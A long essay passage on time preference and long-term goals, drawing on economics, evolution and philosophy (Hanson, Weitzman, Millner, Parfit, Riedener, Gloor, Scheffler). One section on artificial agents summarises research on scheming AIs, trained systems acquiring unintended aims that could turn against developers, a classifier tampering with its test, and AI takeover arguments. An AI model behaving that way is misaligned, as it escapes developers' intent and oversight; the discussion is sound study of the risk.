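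Leaving the money to one's children preserves the lead only if they inherit the patience too. In Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, everyone has the same chance of dying in each period, and each heir receives the whole family fortune but a random degree of patience. Wealth settles into a stable distribution in which patient people are richer on average but never own everything, because sooner or later a spendthrift inherits. (Founders of perpetual trusts try to prevent this.)

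A flat tax on investment returns would leave the 230 years unchanged, since it lowers both groups' growth by the same amount. But an annual 2% levy on large fortunes alone would stop the patient group from gaining once most of its wealth was in such fortunes. Andolfatto and Redekop discuss policies with the opposite effect, such as favourable taxation of investment income and compulsory saving for pensions. They call the result "artificial patience", because people then act as if they discounted the future less than they do.

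People who stand to lose everything may also refuse to go along with it. *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* (Kochov and Song, 2020) describes how the economists Lehrer and Pauzner tested Ramsey's conjecture in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. The most efficient arrangement lets the impatient player take more at first and the patient player take more later. But in the later stage the impatient player would be better off if he stopped cooperating, so he stops, and the arrangement can't last however patient the two players are. Ramsey's improvident families are in much the same position. They owe interest on all they could borrow and keep just enough to stay alive, so they have little to lose by defaulting or by voting to seize the capital.

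The models also mostly assume that each person's discount rate stays the same whatever happens to them. Kochov and Song consider players whose patience depends on how well they are doing. If players become less patient as they do better, the leader's advantage shrinks and an efficient arrangement moves towards an equal split. If they become more patient instead, a small lead can reinforce itself. Andolfatto and Redekop doubt that people become less patient as they get richer, because they see no tendency for people to accumulate less as their wealth grows.

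Even if the most patient people won completely, they might not care much about the distant future. The winners in the example discount at 1%, so the year 3000 hardly counts for them. They may also want nothing from later centuries except a comfortable life for their own descendants.

### Why natural selection favours some impatience

Descendants are the evolutionary counterpart of wealth. If competition always favoured the lowest discount rate, natural selection should have pushed the discount rates of living things towards zero, given how long it has been at work. The main evolutionary models instead imply a rate above zero.

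Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, first consider a world in which each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, as with snakebites. Selection then favours agents who discount at a rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. The death rate matters because an animal that delays breeding may die first. The growth rate matters because a child born earlier can start having children sooner. If a population grows by 1% a year, it will be about 35% larger in thirty years, so a child born then will be a smaller share of it than a child born now. The biologist R. A. Fisher had already compared such a population to capital at compound interest and the birth of a child to the loan of a life, as Collins (2013) discusses in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*.

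With growth of 1% and a death rate of 2%, selection would favour a discount rate of 3%. The favoured rate is higher when dangers to survival, such as droughts, strike everyone together. Robson and Samuelson show that under such dangers, selection can also favour agents who don't discount at a constant rate.

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, derived a discount rate of about 2% a year from the fact that a child carries half of a parent's genes. A blog post on the article, with the same title, explains that in a population of constant size, this relatedness halves the value of a benefit with each generation of delay. This is a rate of ln 2, or 0.69, per generation, which is about 2% a year if a generation lasts about thirty-five years. A benefit thirty generations away would keep less than a billionth of its value.

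The figure of 2% is doubtful. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same main title, *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept Rogers's basic insight about how to derive preferences from reproductive success. But they show that his formula doesn't describe behaviour in evolutionary equilibrium, and that his prediction doesn't follow. According to the blog post, discount rates measured in people are typically above 10% a year, so 2% looks low for what evolution produced.

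Rogers also predicted that young adults would discount more steeply than their elders. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, likewise find that evolved preferences may make younger people "too impatient" and older people "too patient". *Evolution of Impatience* examines why people haven't evolved ever-greater patience, given how much they vary in self-control. In its example of two interacting populations, evolution favours impatience in one and patience in the other, the reverse of what would be efficient.

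Part of the discount rate in these models reflects risk rather than pure time preference. An animal that discounts because it may die before it breeds is more like Ruth, who feared that a disaster would undo her work, than Karl, whose concern simply faded. Creatures that discount at the favoured rate have the most descendants in the long run, but their lineage can last a million years even if no animal in it cares about anything after its own death.

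### Hanson's prediction

In his blog post *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a contest among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. He says nearly all the behaviour this contest has produced is about the short term, because planning far ahead is hard. Predators plan part of a chase, farmers learned to store grain for the winter, and modern organisations manage modest plans a few years long. Hanson argues that further competition will select for units that can plan over longer periods, until the dominant ones both care about the distant future and plan for it effectively.

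Hanson calls this a "race to the top", because any nation, firm or family that learns to plan further ahead benefits without needing the others to agree. He thinks the main obstacle is that long-term plans are usually bad. A manager may lose her job if her five-year plan fails, but a fifty-year plan may not fail until after the planner's career is over. He suggests that betting markets on long-range forecasts could help hold planners to account.

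If ordinary people still won't look far ahead, Hanson would consider freeing some organisations from close human control and letting them compete on their ability to take a long view. For example, investment funds could reinvest everything they earn and survive or fail depending on how well they grow. Such funds would avoid the deaths and unreliable heirs that hold back Ramsey's families. Hanson admits that he is wary of powerful organisations with preferences unlike those of living humans, but he fears that the future will otherwise remain neglected.

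Hanson's argument requires short-sighted competitors to lose. A commenter on another of his posts, *Long Views Are Competitive*, points out that the great powers have largely prevented wars of conquest since 1945, so badly run states survive. The argument also requires long-range plans to work better than quick reactions. If forecasts beyond a few decades stay poor, an organisation that adapts quickly to each surprise may outlast one that follows a plan for the next three centuries.

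Hanson also expects competition to limit what the winners can aim for. He writes that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love without working or even drinking water, while someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living and keep her friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can probably survive the year, but is less likely to last for decades. An organisation that wants to last a thousand years must therefore spend much of its effort on staying competitive, and may have little left for anything else it values. Hanson complains that most people who claim to take a long view debate what they want and ignore these constraints.

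### When the discount rate is uncertain

A low discount rate can also prevail within a single person's thinking. Ines, a planner, gives equal credence to discount rates of 0.1% and 3%. She might split the difference and use 1.55% for everything. The economist Martin Weitzman's reasoning leads elsewhere, because it averages the weights that the rates assign to an outcome instead of the rates themselves. For an outcome *t* years away, the average weight is

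½e^(−0.001t) + ½e^(−0.03t)

The effective rate is the constant rate that would give the outcome the same weight.

| Years ahead | Weight at 0.1% | Weight at 3% | Average weight | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 74% | 87% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 48% | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 37% | under a trillionth | 18% | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | practically none | 0.002% | 0.11% |

At 3%, an outcome a thousand years away has almost no weight, so nearly all of the average weight comes from the lower rate. Ines's doubt therefore only about halves the weight the outcome would have at the lower rate. If she had used 1.55% throughout, the outcome would have kept about a five-millionth of its weight instead of 18%.

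A small doubt would change even Otto's priorities. If he gave 1% credence to the view that he should discount at 0.1% a year, the average weight of an outcome a century away would rise from less than a trillion-trillionth to about 0.9%. But this argument requires Otto to be uncertain about something that affects his discount rate. If he is unsure how likely a disaster is or what his savings will earn, Weitzman's reasoning applies straightforwardly. If his discount rate instead expresses how much he cares, and he knows how much he cares, he has no second rate to average in.

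The averaging also assumes that a benefit today has the same value under both rates and that only the values of later benefits differ. Suppose instead that a benefit in a thousand years has the same value under both. A benefit today would then be worth about ten trillion times as much as the later one at 3%, and 2.7 times as much at 0.1%. The average is about five trillion, which corresponds to an effective rate of 2.93%, so the higher rate now dominates. Ines's uncertainty doesn't give her a reason to compare the two views by holding the value of today's benefits equal rather than the value of distant ones.

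Her effective rate also falls with distance, as Nina's did, which can cause the same reversals. Today, Ines discounts year 101 relative to year 100 at only 0.25%. If her successors in year 100 are still evenly split between the two rates, they will discount year 101 at about 1.5% and may undo what she planned.

Millner, in *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting*, studies a group of planners who hold different theories about discounting. The planners are non-dogmatic, which means that each of them thinks she might later adopt a rival's theory, and gives weight to how good the future will look by the theory she holds then. In Millner's model, the value that planner *i* places on the future in year τ is

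V_i(τ) = U_i(τ) + Σ_s Σ_j f_ij(s) V_j(τ + s)

Here U_i(τ) is well-being in year τ as planner *i* measures it. The number f_ij(s) is the weight she gives to the future's value *s* years later under planner *j*'s theory. Each planner's valuation therefore includes the others' valuations, which in turn include hers. Millner assumes that each planner's weights add up to less than one, which keeps the total value of an endless future finite.

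He proves that all the planners end up with the same rate of pure time preference for the very distant future. This holds even if no planner takes every rival theory seriously. If Ann is open to Ben's theory, Ben to Carla's and Carla to Ann's, that is enough to connect all three.

If two planners have discount rates of 0.1% and 3%, and each has a 1% chance every year of converting to the other's theory, Millner's equations give both a long-run rate of about 0.8%. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the shared rate is about 0.2%. Millner proves in general that the shared rate approaches that of the most patient planner as the weight on rival theories shrinks towards zero. The reason is much the same as in Ines's case: value is discounted least along the paths where a planner stays patient. But if the chance of conversion is exactly zero, each planner keeps her own rate.

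The shared rate always stays above zero because Millner assumes that the weights add up to less than one. This assumption excludes any planner with no pure time preference. At 0.8% a year, moving an outcome another thousand years away removes more than 99.9% of its weight. For money or goods, Millner adds a term for economic growth. When growth is positive, this term uses the lowest η held by any planner. If that η is 1 and the economy grows by 2% a year, the shared rate rises from 0.8% to 2.8%.

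The two planners can also share a discount rate and still disagree about how much to sacrifice. With a 1% chance of conversion, they agree on the weight of year 2,000 relative to year 2,100, but the more patient planner gives both years about 3.3 times as much weight, relative to today, as the other does. Their agreement depends on their willingness to defer to their future opinions. A planner who saw conversion to a rival theory as corruption would have no reason to give that theory any weight now.

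### Artificial agents and long tasks

Engineers could build agents with long time horizons without waiting for centuries of competition to produce them. A system that can manage a construction project for two years is more useful than one that can only answer questions about it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) expects developers to have incentives to train AI systems to optimise over long periods. He uses "episode" for roughly the length of time over which training pushes a system to optimise. If developers reward a system for the state of a software project after one week, the episode is a week, and the reward gives the system no direct reason to care about anything later.

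According to the online essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, success at long tasks and having goals are two aspects of the same thing. The essay says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to think so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Long projects run into surprises, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would rarely finish. The essay concludes that any system that reliably finishes such projects must keep returning to some target.

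The essay adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Humans evolved to want good food and admiring friends, which once led to more descendants, but birth control now lets people satisfy these wants without having more children. Similarly, a system trained on week-long projects could acquire an aim that only correlates with success during the week, and still care about that aim afterwards.

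This argument supports persistence for as long as the task lasts, which may be much shorter than the system's time horizon or much longer. A mason who works on a cathedral for thirty years needs to keep coming back to the plans. He could do that while caring only about his weekly wage, and the cathedral could take two centuries to build without anyone on the site caring what happened to it afterwards. Hanson notes that machine-learning systems selected for the result at the end of a game still mostly respond to what is in front of them. AI systems have come to complete much longer tasks since the essay appeared, but the task lengths reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measure work completed, not how far ahead a system cares. (Researchers have also tried to measure discounting in language models directly.)

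A reviewer of the essay describes several ways a capable system could still be safe. It might care more about acting with integrity than about finishing its project. Its aim might take a form that doesn't lead it to turn against its developers in new situations. Or developers could keep people involved in each decision and avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. In the first two cases, the system could have a long-term goal that doesn't override everything else.

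In *Let's talk about “Convergent Rationality”*, the AI researcher David Krueger questions a broader assumption, that learning systems become more rational given enough capacity and pressure to perform. By "rational" he means that they choose whatever leads to the best outcome by their own standard. His example is a program that learns to classify pictures. If its only goal were accuracy, it would tamper with the test until every picture belonged to one class, and then score 100%. In his experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the chance.

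Krueger's main argument against the thesis is that rationality is largely a design choice. Engineers can make an agent ignore everything beyond a short period, or give it a faulty model of the world. He grants that such limits may fail. One program without memory learned to store information in its surroundings, and a commenter recalled a simulated robot that stored it in the position of its arms. Krueger also thinks there is a good argument that search processes such as training will often produce an agent inside a larger system, because the simplest way to solve a complicated problem may be to create something that pursues the solution. Another commenter argued that anyone who relies on the thesis being false needs strong evidence, because the consequences of a mistake would be serious.

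Even if Krueger's thesis is true, it doesn't imply a long time horizon. An agent can choose perfectly among outcomes and care only about those in the next minute. Another comment on his post illustrates how self-improvement might remove defects, using an agent that can't stop believing 51 is prime. If it built a successor, it wouldn't need to make this belief unchangeable, because it would expect any intelligent agent to discover that 51 is prime. The successor could then find out that 51 is 3 times 17. A steep discount rate is different, because the agent has a reason to pass it on. A machine with Otto's preferences would want its successor to share them, since a successor that worked for the year 3000 would work toward something the machine barely values.

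## The view that a time horizon is part of what an agent values

An agent that wants its successor to share its steep discount rate is protecting what it values, and isn't necessarily making a mistake. Opponents of the convergence claim think the same is true of a person who keeps a short time horizon.

The view goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that people can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but not to set their ends. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser of two goods for oneself. If he is right, the man who took one cookie now over two tomorrow made no error, so the argument from prudence fails at its first step.

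A Humean can still criticize a time horizon that rests on a factual mistake. Suppose Joan cares about nothing that happens after 31 December 2100. If she picked that date because she thinks everyone she loves will be dead by then, she may have miscalculated, since a granddaughter born in 2020 would turn 81 in 2101. Pointing this out would probably extend Joan's horizon by a decade or two, because she already cares about her granddaughter. If Joan has made no such mistake and still doesn't care about 2101, then on Hume's view there is no error to correct.

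### Indifference to Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences on every day except Tuesday poses a problem for this view. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. His preferences are consistent, yet most readers feel that something is badly wrong with him. If they are right, a preference can be irrational without being inconsistent, and Joan's attitude to 2101 may be irrational in the same way.

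Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that the man seems irrational mainly because readers haven't pictured him in enough detail. Richard Chappell sets out her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one reading, the man's indifference ends at midnight on Monday, and he spends Tuesday regretting the appointment he made. His earlier selves plot to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to stop them, almost as if another agent took over his body once a week. Readers may therefore be reacting to how one self treats another.

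On Street's other reading, the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. She supposes that his psychology changes in a weekly cycle, so that on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a monk walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it is much less obvious that he should avoid it.

Chappell objects that this version no longer tests indifference to a date. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preference depends on how pain feels, which happens to differ on Tuesdays. To isolate the day itself, Chappell imagines Indy choosing between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, where a machine ensures that he fully experiences the intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him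 that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and otherwise he looks as irrational as Parfit's original character.

But Chappell's judgment about that last choice rests on intuition, and nobody has found a contradiction in what the man wants. A Humean can agree that such a man would be bizarre and reply that people easily mistake a very strange desire for a faulty one.

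We can adapt Chappell's test for Joan. Suppose she cares about strangers' suffering in general, but not about any that occurs after 2100. If she could prevent either one stranger's headache on 31 December 2100 or another stranger's agony the next day, she would prevent the headache. That choice is about as hard to defend as ignoring suffering that occurs on Tuesdays.

Suppose instead that Joan cares only about her family, the friends she sings with, and a long quarrel over her town's harbour. She expects all of this to be over by 2100, but the date itself plays no part in her thinking. She is indifferent to both strangers, and would be even if both were due to suffer tomorrow.

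If a hidden feature behind the date explains Indy's attitude, his case is different from Parfit's. We would normally expect a hidden feature behind a time horizon, because few people care less about the year 2101 simply because of its date. Examples about Tuesdays don't bear on whether Joan should care about strangers at all, which is a question of impartiality between persons. They challenge people who otherwise care about everyone but make an exception for later centuries.

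### Dates, delays and the exponential standard

Economists usually test whether preferences over time are consistent. Joan passes if her horizon is a fixed calendar date and fails if it is always the same distance from the present.

Suppose Joan's horizon always extends 75 years from the present. In 2026 she would give up a large benefit due in 2110 for a tiny one in 2095. In 2036, with her horizon now at 2111, she would pay to have the large one back, so a trader could exploit her as he did Nina, the hyperbolic discounter. If her horizon instead stays at the end of 2100, she still doesn't care about 2110 when 2036 arrives, so she never reverses the trade. Callender (2022) makes the same point in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* about someone who discounts at 5% for the years 2029 to 2039 and at 10% for 2040 to 2050. The person's plans are stable even though the rate changes, because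 the change is tied to the calendar.

Callender notes that the Humean tradition permits even a "strange fetish" for getting something on a certain date. He thinks disputes about such fetishes are more about how Humean one is than about time.

Callender also questions how exponential discounting became the standard of rationality. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, recommended it for its simplicity and didn't think people ought to discount that way. It became the standard because Strotz proved that anyone who discounts differently may reverse their plans. According to Callender, the proof gets this result by removing the present from the calculation. People mostly care about how soon something will happen, but when an exponential discounter compares two outcomes, the only timing that matters is the gap between them, however far off they are.

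If someone applies this standard to the past by extending her exponential curve backwards, events gain weight the longer ago they happened. At 5% a year, a toothache forty years ago would count more than seven times as much as the same toothache today. Hardly anyone cares about the past in this way. She could instead care less about events the further they are from the present in either direction, but the peak of her curve would then move with the present, and the preference reversals would return. Economists generally avoid the problem by leaving the past out, because nobody can change it.

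The evidence that people fall short of the standard is also weaker than it looks, because few experimenters question the same people twice. Callender cites two experiments that did this. In both, many people's preferences depended on the calendar date, so an apparent reversal in one sitting needn't lead to a real one later. Even a real reversal may be rational if something in between gave the person a reason to change her mind.

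A defender of exponential discounting can reply that reversals are still harmful, and that they are hard to avoid for anyone whose concern for an outcome depends on how near it is. She can also argue that calendar dates are irrelevant, in which case consistency does require a constant discount rate. This is a good argument against a horizon that moves with the present, but it works against Joan's fixed horizon only if dates shouldn't matter to her, and consistency alone can't establish that. Even if Joan accepted that dates shouldn't matter, she could meet the requirement by discounting as steeply as Otto.

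### Projects that give a person reason to go on

The argument so far defends Joan only against the charge of irrationality. Bernard Williams offers a reason to think that what she values is worth keeping. In *Problems of the Self* (1973), he discusses a woman who has lived for centuries by taking an elixir, has run out of things to want, and refuses another dose. He observes that we hold many desires only on the assumption that we will be alive. A man who wants a warm bed tonight wants it only if he will be there to sleep in it. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, give him a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these categorical desires. A person who gave up her categorical desires for the greater good might have little reason left to pursue anything.

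Williams made the related charge that utilitarianism turns a person into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best overall decision, and so attacks the person's integrity (quoted in Lukas Gloor's essay *The Life-Goals Framework*). If "everyone" includes trillions of future people, a person's own projects would hardly ever affect that decision.

However, Williams's reasoning applies to whatever projects people happen to have, including cruel ones and very long-term ones. An engineer who has spent thirty years working on deflecting asteroids would lose as much by switching to the quarrel over the harbour as Joan would by switching to asteroids. People also outgrow their projects and find others worth living for, so a change of horizon needn't leave anyone with nothing to want. Williams gives people a reason to resist a demand to abandon everything they care about, but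 no reason to prefer a short horizon.

Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, makes the stronger claim that people in general have reason to care less about those who will live in the very distant future.

Riedener doesn't rely on pure time preference. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then resumed without anyone noticing, a man whose partner has a birthday "tomorrow" would still have as much reason to buy a present today. Riedener also doubts that weaker family ties could justify caring less about the far future. Distant descendants are at least as closely related to us as strangers alive now, and the chance to help a quadrillion living strangers would outweigh almost anything. He therefore looks for a reason to care less about future people than about strangers alive today.

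Riedener's first reason is authenticity. He imagines Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who has never felt the clarity of mind she praises. She finds meditation tedious, but modern dance moves her. He considers her teaching inauthentic because she devotes herself to a value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks anyone who works for people a million years from now would be in a similar position. He assumes that a good life consists of a variety of goods, such as friendship, achievement and art, and that these will have changed beyond recognition by then. Perhaps people will sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", performances in which magnets move around the audience. We can't appreciate schmusic or predict that it will exist. We could only want these people's lives to be good, whatever that involved. Riedener compares this to celebrating something without knowing whether it is a philosophy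 book, a painting or an orphanage.

His other reason concerns how much meaning helping others gives to one's own life. In an example, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Egan later claims that Imani's life gives his own as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Most people would disagree, even if he had also happened to save Imani's life by hailing a taxi that would otherwise have run her over. Imani's virtues and interests reflect Djamila's care, whereas Egan's contributions were largely accidental. Someone who improves a life a million years from now is at best in Egan's position, because countless events they can't foresee will shape that life after their contribution.

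The number of future people seems to outweigh both reasons. Riedener imagines a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10^24 people, or 10^15 people in expectation. If each counted for only a hundred-thousandth as much as a person today, they would still count for ten billion, more than everyone now alive. He answers that multiplying by a weight like this doesn't capture what is at stake. If a woman made every choice for the sake of the far future, and considered people alive today only to break ties, her life would be alienated from everything she could understand or directly influence. Riedener thinks that morality can't require this of her, however many future people there are. But he accepts that people should probably do much more for the distant future than they do now.

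Riedener's critics can question whether everything good and bad in life will become unrecognisable. He concedes that if pleasure were all that mattered, people could care about it authentically however far in the future it occurs. But people who think other things matter too can still expect agony in the far future to be bad for whoever feels it, and they can want to prevent it without understanding schmusic.

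Riedener's argument also covers less time than it may appear to. He uses "the far future" to mean something like ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, and he counts people living in the next couple of hundred years as roughly our contemporaries. His argument therefore hardly applies to a botanist who wants a seed bank to work in 2200, even though that is a very long-term goal, and it gives Joan no reason to stop at 2100.

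### Goals without a distant outcome

Gloor regards life goals as optional, and his essay describes how someone could think hard about what she wants and still end up with no distant objective. He defines a life goal as a final aim "toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". Someone with a life goal protects it from change, pursues it in every part of her life and looks for better ways to achieve it. A life plan is looser and usually serves needs such as status or companionship. For example, a doctor may care a great deal about saving lives on her ward, but never give money to fight poverty abroad or ask which career would save the most lives.

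Pursuing an outcome strategically can greatly extend a person's time horizon. Gloor considers someone who wants as many happy days as possible. She would do best to treat the next few decades mainly as a means of surviving until medicine can extend life indefinitely, so her ordinary wish to be happy could become a plan covering thousands of years. The plan would benefit a remote future self who might feel to her like another person.

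But a life goal can also be about living in a certain way, which Gloor calls a trajectory-based goal. His example is the Greek hero Achilles, whose goal was arguably to be the bravest warrior. Achilles jumps into every fight, because stopping to weigh the risk isn't what the bravest warrior does. If he had simply wanted as much fame as possible, he would have paused before each battle to consider whether he was likely to survive and win more fame later. Homer's Achilles also cares about undying fame, so Gloor's version is simpler than the one in the *Iliad*. Gloor suggests that being a good parent or partner is a similar goal. A father with this goal acts each day in ways that an imagined judge of character would approve of.

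Suppose a nurse named Joan reflects on the far future for a year and concludes that people in 2400 matter as much as her patients. She then asks what kind of life she wants, and decides to be a nurse who never lets a patient feel like a number. She works at this strategically, by getting more training and leaving a hospital that was making her cynical. Her goal lasts for the rest of her life, but nothing that happens in 2400 could help her achieve it.

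A good judge of character applies the standards of the ideal Joan has chosen, and Gloor doesn't think that one ideal is right for everyone. If her ideal is to be a good person in general, the judge would probably disapprove of her passing up an easy chance to prevent a catastrophe. An ideal of being a good ancestor would lead her to look much further ahead. Gloor also admits that he isn't entirely satisfied with his account of trajectory-based goals.

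His definition creates a difficulty for anyone who treats Joan as proof that reflection can leave a short horizon in place. People with life goals try to prevent those goals from changing, and one reader asked Gloor why he made this part of the definition. If Joan avoids books that might unsettle her, the stability of her goal doesn't tell us where more reflection would lead. (Gloor himself expects that a person's idealised values may depend on how the reflection goes.)

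Even a goal about outcomes can be satiable, meaning that a finite amount of something satisfies it completely, as a finite income gave Ramsey's thrifty families all the enjoyment they could have. If a birdwatcher wants to see every species that breeds in Iceland, seeing them all a second time adds nothing. Satiability doesn't determine a time horizon, though. Someone who wants a particular oak to be standing in the year 3000 has a satiable but very long-term goal, while a speculator may want unlimited money by Friday. A satiable goal can also give someone reason to keep acting. If the oak has a 99% chance of surviving, its owner can still spend money to raise that to 99.9%, and will stop only when something else matters more to her than the extra safety.

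Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, discusses both limits while asking whether advanced AI systems would try to take control of everything. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a perfectly consistent agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected number. Grace observes that such a function may be easy to satiate or may concern only the near future. Joan's could be written as

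U = u(2026) + u(2027) + … + u(2100)

where u(2026) is the value to her of what happens in 2026, and so on. Consistency requires her to rank outcomes in an orderly way, which this formula does. It doesn't require a term for 2101.

Planning far ahead can be a mistake for an agent with a short horizon. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time accumulating resources to invest in better chess. She adds that people often have goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so developers may have limited reason to train AI systems for longer-term goals. But she allows that training for relatively short-term goals might produce very long-term ones.

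### If humanity were about to end

Joan's defenders have assumed that she knows what she values, but the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks most people underestimate how much they depend on the people who will come after them. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, he uses "life after death" to mean that other people will go on living after he has died. His book *Death and the Afterlife* asks what would happen to our values if they didn't.

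The philosopher Niko Kolodny describes Scheffler's two main scenarios in a passage quoted in the Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*. In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, and everyone else dies thirty days after you. In the infertility scenario, which Scheffler takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no more babies are born, but everyone now alive lives a normal lifespan. You don't die early in either case. Kolodny concludes that what disturbs us is the end of humanity itself, "the not-coming-to-be of mere strangers".

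Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they now do. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby lists some of the activities he has in mind, including medical research, political activism and building social institutions. It would be unsurprising if people gave these up, since they often produce results only after decades. But the characters in James's novel lose interest in much more. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they become listless and depressed, and stop caring even about food, sex, art and nature. *After the Meteor Strike*, Amia Srinivasan's review of Scheffler's book in the London Review of Books, highlights his most surprising claim, that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

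The conjecture doesn't require Joan to accept impartiality or any theory of rational choice. Suppose she is a cancer researcher who learns that everyone will die on 1 January 2101. If she then no longer sees much point in going to the laboratory, she will have discovered that she already cared about what happens after 2100.

However, a person's activities can depend on something that isn't one of her goals. A novelist might stop writing if she knew that no one would ever read again, even though she has never done anything to ensure that there will be readers. Joan's dependence on later generations gives her a very long-term goal only if it changes what she does for them.

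The scenarios also make it hard to tell what people would be grieving for. In the infertility scenario, humanity has no future, but the people now alive also face old age with nobody younger to nurse them or run the power stations. In the doomsday scenario, your children and friends may be among those who die. If people despaired in either case, they might be reacting partly to what would happen to themselves or those they love. To find out whether people care more about their own survival or humanity's, one could ask them to compare a world in which everyone now alive lives for centuries but has no successors with a world in which people die at the usual age and new generations follow. People might also adapt to the end of humanity by giving more of their time to music, friendship and looking after each other.

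The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about behaviour, but Scheffler supports it with a novel and with his readers' reactions to imagined disasters. Those reactions may be a poor guide to what people would do. Researchers could test the conjecture better by asking different groups to imagine that humanity will end thirty days, a hundred years or a thousand years after their deaths, and that they will be well cared for in old age, then asking how they would spend their time. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would show whether the length of humanity's future makes a difference.

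Scheffler's wording suggests that a fairly short future might be enough to make our activities worthwhile. He writes that we know humanity won't last forever, and that most of us assume it will survive us "at least for a while". People who know that the sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable still look for cures for cancer. If nothing were worth doing without a further generation to follow, the last generation's activities would be worthless, and so would those of every generation before it, back to ours. Anyone who thinks that life is worthwhile now and that humanity will end some day must therefore think that the worth of what we do depends only partly on later generations.

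How long a future people need depends on how strong that dependence is. Suppose each generation's activities have a value of 1 in themselves, plus a share *s* of the total value of the next generation's activities. If there are *n* generations including the present one, ours gets the fraction

1 − s^n

of the value that it would get from an endless future. If *s* is a half, seven generations are enough for more than 99% of that value, so humanity would need to last only about 180 years beyond the present generation, counting thirty years for each of the other six. If *s* is nine-tenths, it would take 44 generations, or about 1,300 years, to reach 99%. Nobody has measured *s*, and it may differ between a cancer researcher and someone who looks after an ancient temple. If Joan's is a half, she could give up her cut-off at 2100 and still hardly mind if humanity died out before the year 3000.

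## How far ahead people plan and act

Even a horizon that ends in 2100, like Joan's, is long by the standards of household finance. The US Federal Reserve Board conducts the Survey of Consumer Finances every three years. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022* (Aladangady, Bricker and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 results. The survey asks families which period matters most when they plan their saving and spending: the next few months, the next year, the next few years, the next five to ten years, or longer than ten years. These choices can't distinguish someone saving for retirement in fifteen years from someone endowing a chapel for fifteen centuries.

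Records of what people do can reveal longer horizons, but they need interpreting, because the distant effects of an action may be side effects rather than goals. A farmer who drains a marsh for next summer's harvest may shape the valley for a thousand years, even though he is only aiming at the harvest.

### Household plans

People look different distances ahead depending on what they are planning. In a nationally representative panel of 609 Americans, the median person looked a few months ahead for spending and a few years ahead for saving. Most surveys ask about spending and saving together. In *Everything in Its Own Time*, Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues (2025) point out that this seems to assume people use one horizon for both, and for investing and retirement too. The New York Fed asks separately about retirement, but its nine answer options run only from the next day to "longer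 than 10 years".

These questions can't show whether someone has a very long-term goal. A couple who budget month by month may also send money to a seed bank every December, but they will still answer "the next few months" when asked which period matters most for their spending. And people who choose the longest period may be thinking of their own pensions.

### Everyday thoughts

Psychologists have also studied how far ahead people think. One team texted 492 American adults six times a day for three days and asked about their most recent thought. The participants were 29 years old on average, and about half were students. In 6,686 reports, they marked each thought as about the past, the present, the future, or no particular time. They could choose more than one category, and anything over five minutes ahead counted as the future.

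About 30% of the thoughts concerned the future and 9% the past. Of the thoughts about the future, half concerned later the same day, 14% reached more than a year ahead, and 6% reached more than ten years ahead. Only a tiny number went beyond fifty years or past the person's own death. Thoughts about more than ten years ahead therefore made up roughly 1.8% of all thoughts, or about 17 minutes of a sixteen-hour day if the texts caught a fair sample of waking life. For a 29-year-old, these thoughts could all be about her own career, house and children.

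Nearly three-quarters of the thoughts about the future involved planning. *On the Nature of Everyday Prospection*, a review of research on how people imagine the future, also supports the view that they do so mostly to plan for immediate needs and goals. This would explain why thoughts about the distant future are so rare, since people usually have more decisions to make about the near future.

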